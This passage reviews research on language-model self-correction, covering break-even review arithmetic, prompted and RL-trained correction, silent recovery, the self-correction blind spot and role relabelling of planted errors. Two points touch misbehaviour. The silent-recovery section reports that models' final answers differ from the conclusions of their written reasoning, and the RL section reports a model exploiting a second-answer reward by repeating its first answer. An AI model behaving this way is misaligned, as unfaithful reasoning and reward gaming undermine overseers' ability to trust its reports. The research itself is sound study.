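DeepSeek has a smaller margin for error than GPT-3.5. It repaired 5 wrong answers and had 470 right ones, so the review does net harm if it spoils more than 1.1 per cent of the right ones. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 and had 332 right, so its threshold is 13.6 per cent. Li asked for corrections to wrong solutions only, so nobody knows whether either model would stay below its threshold.

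The same gap affects Li's most encouraging result. In up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, GPT-3.5 corrected 68 per cent of its errors and Claude corrected 61 per cent. Each extra round gives a model another chance to reach the right answer, but in ordinary use it would also increase the risk that the model replaces an answer that was already correct.

### Prompted models in 2026

The 2023 results no longer describe current models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that reviewing their own answers raised the models' average accuracy in every test, though the gains varied widely.

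The gains were largest on satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, since the model only has to substitute the values and see whether each condition holds. All five models improved significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76 to 94 per cent without any right answer being changed to a wrong one, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97 to 100.

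Stav and colleagues published the shares of all questions on which each model fixed a wrong first answer or spoiled a right one. Dividing the fixed share by the share of first answers that were wrong gives $c$, and dividing the spoiled share by the share that were right gives $h$. The table shows $c$ and $h$ for some of their results on the puzzles, hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

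| Model and test | $A$ | $h$ | $c$ | $c$ needed to break even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, puzzles | 76% | 0% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 35% | 38% | 20% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reasoning | 84% | 3% | 25% | 18% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, expert questions | 17% | 52% | 19% | 10% | +7.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained seven points on the expert questions even though it changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. Such a gain is poor evidence that the model recognised its errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview seems to have judged its answers much better on the reasoning questions, but it gained only one point, which wasn't statistically significant.

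Reviewing an answer tended to help more when the answer was easier to verify. Stav and colleagues had two language models score each kind of reasoning question by how easily one can verify an answer, and the scores correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from a review. A review did little or nothing for questions such as which film to recommend, where there is nothing definite to check. In a word game, where there is often no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns and did worse.

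Tasks like the puzzles suit self-correction because the question includes the conditions a correct answer must meet, so the model can check its answer without outside help. A mistake made in finding the answer won't usually recur in the check, because checking is a different operation. The model can't check its Danube estimate this way, since even a wrong guess of 4,000 km satisfies every condition in the question.

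#### Where a review still does harm

Zhang (2026) found less favourable results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, testing 29 models with publicly available weights on three tasks, for 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell in 39 of them when the models reviewed their own answers. These were 20 of 28 combinations on yes-or-no questions about a short passage, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

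Yes-or-no questions test self-correction cleanly because every change either fixes a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Llama-3.1-70B changed 35 per cent of its wrong answers and 5.4 per cent of its right ones. If each change counts as a rejection, $d'$ is about 1.2, so the model could to some extent tell which answers were wrong. Its accuracy still fell by a percentage point, because 89 per cent of its first answers were right and it would have had to fix 46 per cent of the wrong ones to break even.

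The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models with the same yes-or-no questions. All five lowered accuracy on average, and a neutral wording lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch led the models to correct more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they made wrong rose faster. At the other extreme, OLMo-3-7B kept all 1,301 of its readable maths answers, so the review didn't change their accuracy, though in 432 of those cases the model gave no explicit verdict and the procedure kept the answer by default.

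Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17 to 43 per cent on school maths, the largest gain Zhang discusses on that task. But *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 84 per cent for the same model on the same test without any review. Zhang's set-up evidently produced very poor first answers, the unfair starting point that Kamoi and colleagues warned about, and the review made up only part of the shortfall.

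One can try to predict which answers a review would improve and review only those. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, reviewing everything cut accuracy from 81 to 72 per cent, while reviewing selectively raised it to 86. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on the cause-and-effect questions, reviewing selectively left accuracy at 56 per cent, while reviewing everything would have raised it to 84. Zhang calls these results exploratory, but they suggest that a fixed rule to always or never review ignores useful information in some cases.

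Both studies leave out the leading models of late 2026, so how well those models correct themselves when prompted is an open question. The break-even arithmetic still applies to them. The better their first answers, the less a review can add and the more careful it must be.

### Training models to correct themselves

Prompting relies on the checking ability a model already has. Developers can also train that ability, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the behavior that earned a reward is strengthened.

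Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the simpler method of showing a model examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. The model got better at correcting first answers collected before training, but worse at correcting the new first answers it wrote itself. Its errors had changed during training, so practice on the old ones didn't carry over. The same problem could affect any test that uses injected errors, since a model may handle those quite differently from the errors it makes now.

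Rewarding the second answer didn't work by itself either. The model learned to give its best answer at once and then repeat it, which earns the same reward as making a mistake and fixing it. Kumar and colleagues addressed this by training the model in two stages. They first rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to what the model would have written before this training. They then rewarded both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

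"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" describes training Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers and testing it on 500 competition maths problems. Before training, reviewing its answers cut the model's accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent. After training, reviewing them raised its accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. The share of wrong answers that the model fixed rose only from about 10 to 14.5 per cent, but the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones fell from 30 to 2.3 per cent. Had that second share stayed at 30 per cent, reviewing would still have lowered the trained model's accuracy, so the improvement came mainly from the model learning when not to change an answer.

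Training only the first answer didn't have this effect. It raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 59.4 per cent after the model reviewed its answers, so improving the model's maths didn't by itself make it better at checking its work.

#### Rewarding the critic

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic model to comment on another model's answers. Both started as copies of the same base model, so this is close to self-correction.

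They first rewarded the critic based on what happened to the answer after its critique. When the critic earned a reward for any right final answer, it became too conservative, spoiling fewer right answers but fixing hardly any more wrong ones. When it earned 1 point for a repaired answer and only 0.2 for a right answer left intact, it became too aggressive. In each case it got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. The rewards changed how strict it was much more than how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

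Xi and colleagues therefore rewarded the critic first for correct verdicts alone, then for useful advice as well. With Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths, the system's accuracy was 45.7 per cent without a critic, 51.8 per cent with a critic trained only on examples, and 58.4 per cent with the new critic. The new critic's verdicts were correct 85 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the critic trained only on examples. The system also used computation more efficiently than a majority vote over three times as many independent answers, a comparison that the 2023 debate had failed.

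#### Better checking or stricter checking

Ma and colleagues trained a single model to alternate between solving a problem and checking its solution. Training on about 3,100 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on competition maths from 51.0 to 81.6 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. Most of that gain can't be attributed to self-correction, because the same model reached 80.2 per cent after training on a similar number of long worked solutions from another reasoning model, and the developer's own trained version scored 83.2.

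Models usually check an answer by solving the problem again and seeing whether the results match. Ma and colleagues suspected that the first solution influences the second, and taught models to verify the answer without solving the problem again. They preferred this method because its verdicts were more balanced, whereas models that solved the problem again were biased towards accepting the answer.

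In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) had a small model write a verdict after each step of its reasoning, and used reinforcement learning to reward it when its verdict on the final answer was correct. Averaged over five maths tests, the model recognised 11.4 per cent of its wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 42.6 per cent after.

The table separates discrimination from strictness in both studies. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

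| Model and way of checking | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ (criterion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, solving again | 57% | 9% | 1.52 | 0.59 |
| Ma and colleagues, without solving again | 68% | 17% | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| Xu and colleagues, before reinforcement learning | 11% | 1% | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Xu and colleagues, after it | 43% | 10% | 1.08 | 0.73 |

(The Ma rows are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their other two models show no gain in discrimination either.)

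In both cases, the change that helped the checker catch more errors mostly made it stricter. The comparison is slightly unfair to Xu and colleagues, because their model also got better at maths, and the errors it still made afterwards may have been harder to spot. Even so, on these figures, the fourfold increase in recognised errors could come almost entirely from a greater readiness to reject answers rather than from better self-knowledge.

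The verdicts also did not improve the answers. Xu and colleagues' model solved 48.4 per cent of problems when it wrote its verdicts and 48.5 per cent when they switched the verdicts off, compared with 41.2 per cent for the model they started from, so the improvement came from training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that training a model only to judge its own answers improves the answers it gives. Training in self-criticism can therefore prevent errors, even if the model then fixes few of those it makes.

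### Silent recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models often stop partway through and write something like "Wait, I made a mistake" without being asked to review their work. But in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found few real corrections in ordinary reasoning. When a model's answer was right, its reasoning had usually been right throughout, and when the answer was wrong, the error usually persisted to the end.

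To get more cases to study, the researchers planted mistakes. For each maths problem, GPT-5 wrote a piece of reasoning with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. The researchers placed it at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They then compared the conclusion of the reasoning with the model's final answer.

The models' final answers often differed from the conclusions of their reasoning. In one problem, a version of DeepSeek-R1 carried the false sum through its whole reasoning and concluded that the answer was $20, but then gave the correct final answer, $18. Across three such models, this happened in 55 to 78 per cent of school maths problems, while the models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6 per cent. Similarly, in the 5 × 16 = 96 test, Llama-3.3-70B often reached the right answer without mentioning the false line.

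The reasoning model Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered from the planted mistake openly more often than silently. It recovered openly in 43 per cent of the school problems and 82 per cent of the harder ones, and silently in another 20 and 11 per cent.

Phan and colleagues call this a hidden ability to criticise, and they tested two more ordinary explanations. The models also recovered on new problems that had never been public, which suggests they weren't just recalling memorised answers to well-known test problems. They still recovered when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that they ignored the reasoning and solved the problem afresh.

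The researchers also averaged the models' activations during final answers that followed a planted mistake, and subtracted the average for answers that followed sound reasoning. Adding this difference to a model's activations made the model better at identifying mistakes in other tests, and subtracting it made the model worse. This is good evidence that the models represent something related to error.

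It is weaker evidence that they noticed the particular mistake. A model that recalculates 3 + 4 while writing its final answer will get 7, whether or not it detected that the earlier 6 was wrong. Either way, the reasoning will mislead anyone who reads it to find out how the model reached its answer, because it supports a different answer.

Silent recovery was much rarer for natural errors. Phan and colleagues report a rate of 1.9 per cent or less, but that is a share of all problems, and in the great majority there was no error to recover from. Among only the school problems where a model's own reasoning had gone wrong, the final answer was right in roughly 5 to 11 per cent of cases, still far below the rate for planted mistakes.

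They take this to mean that models don't use their critical ability on their own errors. A simpler explanation is that the models' own errors occur on harder problems. The planted mistakes were slips in problems that the models could mostly solve. The largest DeepSeek-R1 version got more than 94 per cent of the school problems right when left alone, so its natural errors come from the few per cent it finds hardest. A model that failed to solve a problem the first time will often fail again, whoever made the mistake. To find out whether authorship matters, researchers have to show the model the same error twice, once as its own and once as someone else's.

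## The same error shown as the model's own and as someone else's

Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to compare how a model handles the same error when it appears as the model's own and when it appears as the user's. Suppose a user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the words "The answer is 3" follow under the assistant label, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the false answer, and the model replies. In Tsui's illustration, the model adds nothing in the first version but explains at some length in the second that 1 + 1 is 2.

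Unlike the people in the switched-syllogism experiments, the model isn't given a rival answer, so disagreeing with one can't make it more critical. The user also doesn't ask the model to check for errors, because Tsui wanted the two versions to differ as little as possible.

### The blind spot as a ratio

The self-correction blind spot is the shortfall in correcting an error in the model's own turn, compared with the same error in a user's message. Let $a_m$ be the share of problems that the model ends up getting right when the error is in its own turn, and $a_u$ the share when the error is in the user's message. Then

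$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{a_m}{a_u}.$$

A score of 0 means the error's position makes no difference. A score of 1 means the model fixes some errors in users' messages but none in its own turn. A negative score means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

One version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reached the right answer in 36.3 per cent of school maths problems when the error was in its own turn and in 55.6 per cent when the error was in the user's message. That gives

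$$1 - \frac{0.363}{0.556} = 1 - 0.653 = 0.347,$$

so the model lost about a third of its successes when the error moved into its own turn.

Dividing by $a_u$ is meant to separate the blind spot from ignorance, since a model that can't solve a problem will fail wherever the error appears. But the ratio can be large even when the gap is small. On the hardest problems in the benchmark, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.0 per cent with the error in its own turn and 18.1 per cent with it in the user's message, a gap of 16 points and a blind spot of 0.89. On the easiest problems, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7 and 99.7 per cent, a gap of 57 points but a blind spot of 0.57. Judging how many fixable errors a model leaves uncorrected requires both the gap and the ratio.

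### Three sets of errors

The easiest dataset has 286 questions that need almost no reasoning, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. Tsui paired each question with a wrong answer, which was either off by one or the wrong one of the two options.

The next set has 1,313 school maths problems. For each one, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into one step of a correct solution. The mistake could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or an error in carrying out a good plan. A second model then followed the faulty reasoning to confirm that it led to a wrong answer.

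The hardest dataset has 448 competition maths problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 produced. These mistakes are more realistic because a model actually made them, though not the model under test.

In the main version of the two maths tests, the planted text stops before the final answer, so the model can still correct the error. The table gives the average share of correct final answers for 14 models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off.

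| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Competition maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across models and datasets. Tsui got similar results when sampling was more random, and when answers to the competition problems could be four times as long.

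The blind spot appears in commercial models too. On school maths, the blind spot was 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models are now old, and Tsui's figures don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

#### Stopping too soon

For some models, the test partly measures whether they continue writing at all. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B fixed one of the 286 simple errors in its own turn, but about 25 per cent of the errors in competition maths. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because the model doesn't find 1 + 1 harder than competition problems.

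A likelier explanation is that "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply. When the sentence appears as the model's own output, the model can end its turn there, but when it appears in a user's message, the model has to write something. Tsui counted empty replies as failures and found many in some models. The blind spot was also much larger when the planted text already gave an answer.

The failures are still harmful, because the user receives the answer 3. But a model that stops early needs a different fix from one that rereads its sum and accepts it.

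### What "Wait" does

The last column of the table shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent, without further training or any information about what was wrong. "But" and "However" helped less. In school maths, they raised the share of right answers from 18 to about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for "Wait".

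The effect is less strange because language models continue text, and "Wait" usually comes before a second thought, which makes a correction a likely continuation. Models also wrote words like "Wait" more often unprompted when the error was in a user's message, by 180 per cent in school maths and 74 per cent in competition maths.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" without having it added for them. QwQ-32B, for example, began 77 per cent of its successful corrections in competition maths with the word. Blind spots in reasoning models were small, and some were negative. Qwen3 allows a close comparison because the same model can run with its reasoning mode on or off. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 12 per cent of the time on average with the mode off and 84 per cent with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the average to 88 per cent.

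So for planted errors, adding the word "Wait" can help about as much as training a model to reason. The benchmark contains only wrong solutions, so the scores measure how often "Wait" leads to a correction but not how often it would make a correct answer wrong. They therefore don't show whether it should be added to every answer.

In school maths, "Wait" repaired an extra 61 per cent of wrong solutions. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time and "Wait" repairs its ordinary errors at the same rate. By the break-even arithmetic from the previous section, "Wait" would then do net harm if it spoiled more than about 3 per cent of the right answers. Several of the models in that section spoiled more than that when researchers asked them to review their work.

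### Training on corrections

Tsui suspects that models rarely correct themselves because their training data contains few examples of self-correction. People who write sample answers for a model usually submit a polished version without false starts. In datasets of such answers, only 5 to 10 per cent of the examples contained a correction word such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The typical example contained 30 such words in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

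That contrast is partly due to length, since a reasoning model's output can run to many pages and Tsui counted words per example. The better evidence is that fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0 per cent.

The worked example above comes from this experiment. Fine-tuning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot in school maths from 0.971 to 0.347. The model's accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent, but its accuracy on errors in users' messages fell from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent, which also lowers the blind spot score. If accuracy on users' errors had stayed at 65.2 per cent, the blind spot would have been 0.443. So about 15 per cent of the apparent improvement came from the model getting worse at correcting users.

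A related comparison used the shuffled-objects problems of Tyen and colleagues. Llama-3.3-70B got 93 per cent right when the error was in the user's message and 13 per cent when it was in the model's own turn. DeepSeek's version of the same model, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, got 97 and 95 per cent respectively.

### A direction that tracks the role

Tsui also looked for the gap inside two small models and found a direction (a fixed pattern of change in a model's activations) that tracks whether text belongs to the user's turn or the model's. Tsui then shifted the activations along this direction while the model dealt with an error in its own turn.

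At a moderate strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of right answers in school maths from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 19.0 to 31.4 per cent. Shifts of the same size in a random direction left both models' scores about the same, and shifts in the opposite direction lowered them. The text stayed the same, so the models' internal record of the role must have some influence on whether they correct an error.

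But the shift closed only 38 per cent of the gap between the two positions for Llama and 18 per cent for Qwen. A stronger shift closed more of the gap, but at that strength the random and opposite shifts also began to change some scores, which makes the results harder to interpret. Tsui calculated the direction from the school maths problems, but it also helped both models with competition maths. On the simple questions, it clearly helped Llama but not Qwen, which had only a small blind spot there.

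### Errors the models really made

The results so far concern errors that someone else inserted under the assistant label. Tsui also showed three small models errors they had made themselves, placing each model's own errors in a user message. If the assistant label were the main obstacle to correction, the models should have corrected most of these errors.

When the errors were presented as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them across maths problems and factual questions. Tsui calls these rates a lower bound, and they do come from small models and from problems those models had already failed. But even if a model had corrected none of these errors when they were shown as its own, presenting them as someone else's would have fixed only about one in ten.

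The same models did much better with errors that GPT-4 had made. All the errors in the table below appeared in a user's message. The last column leaves out two sets of olympiad-level problems, which makes it a fairer comparison with the GPT-4 column.

| Model | GPT-4's errors, competition maths | Its own errors, all maths | Its own errors, without olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 65.8% | 6.1% | 10.5% |
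| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

For the two Qwen models, who actually made the error seems to matter far more than who the label says made it. For Llama, the difference in the last comparison could be chance. A likely reason for the Qwen result is that a model's own errors come only from problems it gets wrong, as discussed in a later section.

This limits what one can expect from the popular advice to have a model review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends it partly on the hypothesis that the work will then look like outside input and no longer trigger the blind spot, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new conversation may help for other reasons, such as removing misleading context. But in Tsui's results, changing only the label left about nine in ten of the models' own errors uncorrected.

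### Changing the role and keeping the request the same

*Self-Correction Bench* changes more than the apparent author, because the model continues a turn already under way when the error is its own but starts a new turn when the error is in a user's message. Chen, Su and colleagues removed that difference in their June 2026 study, which supplied this report's opening case. In all of their conditions, the model answers the same request to audit its reasoning, so it can't fail just by treating its turn as finished.

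They first let a model reason about a problem, then added a false claim as an extra thought and let the model continue for two turns. If the model didn't correct the claim, the problem went into the test. The audit request then came in five conditions:

1. The claim appears only in the model's own reasoning.
2. A user's message repeats the claim with "Wait" in front of it.
3. A user's message repeats the claim and nothing else.
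4. A calculator seems to return the claim as its output.
5. A system message repeats the claim in a block labelled "memory".

The original claim stayed in the model's reasoning throughout, so the last four conditions showed it twice. The copy matched the original character for character. A judge model then decided whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong, and a correct final answer alone didn't count.

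The researchers tested nine models on school arithmetic and two kinds of logic problem, in 12 combinations with 30 tasks each. In 10 combinations, at least one of the new roles significantly raised the share of replies in which the model named the error. The best role in each of these 10 raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The effect remained significant in nine combinations after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

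The table shows the percentage of replies that named the error in some of these combinations.

| Model and problems | Own reasoning only | User, with "Wait" | User | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 40 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 57 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 60 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 60 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
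| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 83 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

The two combinations without a significant effect were gpt-oss-20B on arithmetic and Qwen2.5-72B on a multiple-choice logic test. Both models already named most of the errors in their own reasoning, so they had little room to improve.

The false claim in the ordering puzzles was that one of five things ranked above another, when the clues implied the reverse. A model can't check such a claim by redoing one sum, so the result also holds for errors that aren't obvious at a glance.

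The calculator results fit poorly with the idea that models simply criticise anything they didn't write. Llama-3.3-70B named the error in 3 per cent of the arithmetic problems when a calculator seemed to have made it and in 60 per cent when a user did, though neither copy was labelled as the model's own. The researchers warn that chat formats represent tool output in different ways, and one of the models they tested has no tool role, so part of this variation may be technical.

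#### Repeating the claim

In every condition but the first, the researchers point out the one wrong claim. That alone could explain the gain, since Tyen and colleagues found that models correct errors better when told where the errors are.

To test whether repetition explained the gain, Chen, Su and colleagues repeated the claim at the same point in the conversation but kept it inside the model's own reasoning. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B named 23 per cent of the errors, compared with 17 per cent when the claim appeared once and 70 per cent when the second copy was in the memory block. So repetition can't account for much of the gain.

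#### Neutral wrappers

The memory block also sets the claim apart from the surrounding text, so the researchers tried wrappers that did this without giving the claim a role. Qwen named 33 per cent of the errors with plain brackets, 37 per cent with "NOTE:" in front of the claim, and 40 per cent with a meaningless pair of tags. Setting the claim apart was therefore enough to produce up to 23 points of the 53-point gain.

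The researchers attribute the other 30 points to the role, but another of their experiments suggests this isn't quite right. They kept the claim in a system message but changed the label on the block. Qwen named 63 per cent of the errors when the label was "retrieved" instead of "memory", and 50 per cent when it was "note". With the nonsense label "xqzy", it named only 30 per cent, no better than with plain brackets.

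For Qwen, the system role did little without a meaningful label. A plain user message, at 43 per cent, was also only slightly ahead of the best neutral wrapper. Qwen seems to respond instead to a sign that the text is a record it can consult and dispute. The researchers ran these controls only on Qwen, so it is unknown whether other models behave the same way.

#### Warnings

Qwen named fewer errors in its reasoning when warned about possible mistakes than when asked to audit it. The researchers left the claim in Qwen's reasoning and replaced the audit request with a warning. Qwen named 3 per cent of the errors when warned that previous thoughts might contain errors, and none when warned that intermediate arithmetic might be wrong. It named 23 per cent when asked to restate the intermediate results and then verify them, slightly more than with the original audit request.

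Some of the drop in the first two results may come from removing the original request's instruction to identify any wrong result explicitly. A model that is only warned about errors may be less likely to mention one it finds.

The wording of the request also affects the size of the main result. Across five wordings, the memory block produced gains of 53, 7, 40, 27 and 30 points. The main experiments used the wording that produced the gain of 53. The wording that produced the gain of 7 asked the model to point out any wrong value "by name". That gain was small enough to be chance, and the researchers draw no strong conclusion from it. The average across all five wordings is 31 points, which is probably a better guide to the memory block's effect on Qwen.

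#### Claims a model can name

Chen, Su and colleagues explain their results with what they call addressability, the ability to treat a claim as a separate object that can be named and rejected. A model gets a lot of practice responding to what users and tools tell it, but little practice picking out a sentence in its own reasoning and saying it is wrong. When asked to audit its reasoning, it therefore falls back on solving the problem again.

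When the claim is returned to the model as a memory, the model can write something like "the memory says 96, but 5 × 16 is 80". This explanation fits the controls fairly well. Brackets make a claim easier to pick out, and a label such as "memory" also gives the model a name for it, while a general warning does neither.

It also fits a test of established methods that make a model review its work repeatedly. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it. On Qwen's arithmetic problems, this lowered the share of errors named from 30 to 7 per cent, while the memory block raised it to 80. The 30 per cent comes from a rerun of the condition that earlier gave 17 per cent, which shows how much results can vary with such small samples. Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's share from 32 to 63 per cent, so extra passes don't always hide the error.

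There is no direct evidence yet for addressability inside the models. The researchers tried to predict from Qwen's final-layer activations whether it would name the error on a given task, but the predictions were no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

### Naming the error and reaching the right answer

The two studies measure correction differently, though they seem to agree that a model corrects more errors when the errors appear to come from someone else. Tsui counts a correct final answer, while Chen, Su and colleagues count a reply that names the false claim. When Chen, Su and colleagues also scored final answers, the large effect disappeared.

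| Model and condition | Named the error | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, own reasoning only | 17% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, user | 43% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, memory | 70% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, own reasoning only | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, user | 60% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, calculator | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, memory | 87% | 57% |

None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, but with 30 tasks per condition, the estimates are imprecise. The memory block's effect on Llama's final answers could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

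Llama's results show that how often a model objects to an error can differ widely from how often it gets the problem right. It almost never objected to the calculator's false product, yet got 87 per cent of those problems right. It usually objected to the memory, but then got only 57 per cent right. The researchers suggest that a model that openly commits to a replacement value sometimes commits to another wrong one, while a model that recovers silently, as described in the previous section, starts again without being tied to any value.

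The final answers in the audit experiment seem at first to contradict Tsui, who found a large gap in accuracy between errors shown as the model's own and errors shown as someone else's. Llama-3.3-70B got only 28 per cent of Tsui's school maths problems right when the error was in its own turn. In the audit experiment, it got 70 per cent right with the error in its own reasoning.

Differences between the set-ups explain at least some of this. Tsui's models continued a faulty solution without being asked to check it, and the planted reasoning led directly to a wrong answer. In the audit experiment, the false claim was an extra thought added to reasoning that the model had produced normally, and the model was then explicitly asked to look for errors. It therefore had a reason to start again and sound reasoning to work from. Because 70 to 77 per cent of the answers were already right, there was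 also much less room for a new role to improve the results.

So the audit experiment doesn't show that the role never affects final answers, and *Self-Correction Bench* doesn't show that a model asked to check its own turn will usually fail to get past an error there. As in the opening case, which measure matters depends on whether anyone needs a record of the error.

Every planted claim in *Self-Correction Bench* is false, as in the audit experiment, so neither study can show whether a model that catches more errors is better at telling true claims from false ones or just readier to object. This matters more for measuring whether a model names an error than for measuring whether its final answer is right, because a model that wrongly doubts a correct sum will often recompute it and get the same result. Chen, Su and colleagues expect wrongful objections to be rare.

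### Explanations for the gap

The models' failure to correct planted errors as their own can't simply be due to a lack of ability, because the same models corrected most of the school maths errors when these were in a user's message. The evidence suggests that they did lack the ability to correct many of the natural errors, since they failed to correct most of them even in a user's message.

Finding the error also takes ability. Chen, Su and colleagues knew which claim was false because they had written it. In ordinary use, somebody would have to find the suspicious claim before relabeling it, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't do this. It would need a separate detector, such as a check for places where several attempts at the same problem disagree.

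Tsui's explanation is that models have seen too few examples of self-correction. The fine-tuning experiment and the near absence of the gap in most reasoning models support this well, though showing that more examples can reduce the gap doesn't quite show that a lack of them caused it. Training in reasoning also isn't always enough. In the audit experiment, Qwen3-30B named only 53 per cent of the errors in its own reasoning, even with its reasoning mode on. The memory block raised that to 83 per cent.

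Chen, Su and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how models handle roles. They argue that "Wait" is incidental, because a user's message containing only the claim usually worked at least as well as one that began with "Wait". That comparison shows that "Wait" adds nothing to a user's message, but it is little evidence about Tsui's experiment, in which the word appeared in the model's own turn and nearly closed the gap in final answers without any change of role. So the role can't be the only thing that matters, though Tsui's experiment with activations is good evidence that it matters somewhat.

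These two explanations can be combined. A model probably learns during chat training to reply to a user's claims and to continue its own sentences. If so, the gap should be small in a model that has had only pre-training and should grow as developers train it for conversation. Measuring the same model at several points in its training would test this. Including correct claims among the false ones would also show whether the model had learned to judge other people's statements better or only to object to them more.

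## How a model's earlier answer affects its later judgement

A model's earlier answer can affect its later judgement even when nobody has planted an error in that answer. The answer stays in the conversation, and the model may have to rate it, defend it or decide whether to keep it.

An answer can be a model's own in three senses: the model generated it, it appears in the model's turn under the assistant label, or someone has told the model that it wrote the answer. These usually occur together, but a developer can separate them. For example, the developer can paste a program GPT-5 wrote into a user message in a new conversation, so that it no longer appears in GPT-5's turn. The developer can also falsely add "another model wrote this", or paste a program by Claude into GPT-5's turn. Many experiments change two of these conditions at once, which makes their results hard to compare.

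People tend to think better of an option after choosing it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found the same bias in language models, and it was stronger when the models seemed to be in control of the choice. This bias differs from self-preference, in which a model favours its own output over another's, because the model judges a single answer and all that changes is whether the model chose it.

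### Deciding again with the first answer in view

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose which of two numbers was a city's latitude. Each model then saw the question again and made a final choice. The second prompt sometimes included the model's first answer, in its own turn, and sometimes had "xx" there instead.

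The second prompt also offered advice from another language model. It stated that model's accuracy on these questions, from 50 to 100 per cent, and gave either the model's answer or another "xx" in its place. The researchers invented this adviser and set its answers to agree or disagree with the first choice. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 arrangements.

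Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. The table breaks these rates down by advice. The last two columns give the gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first choice and the confidence an ideal reasoner would have had, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

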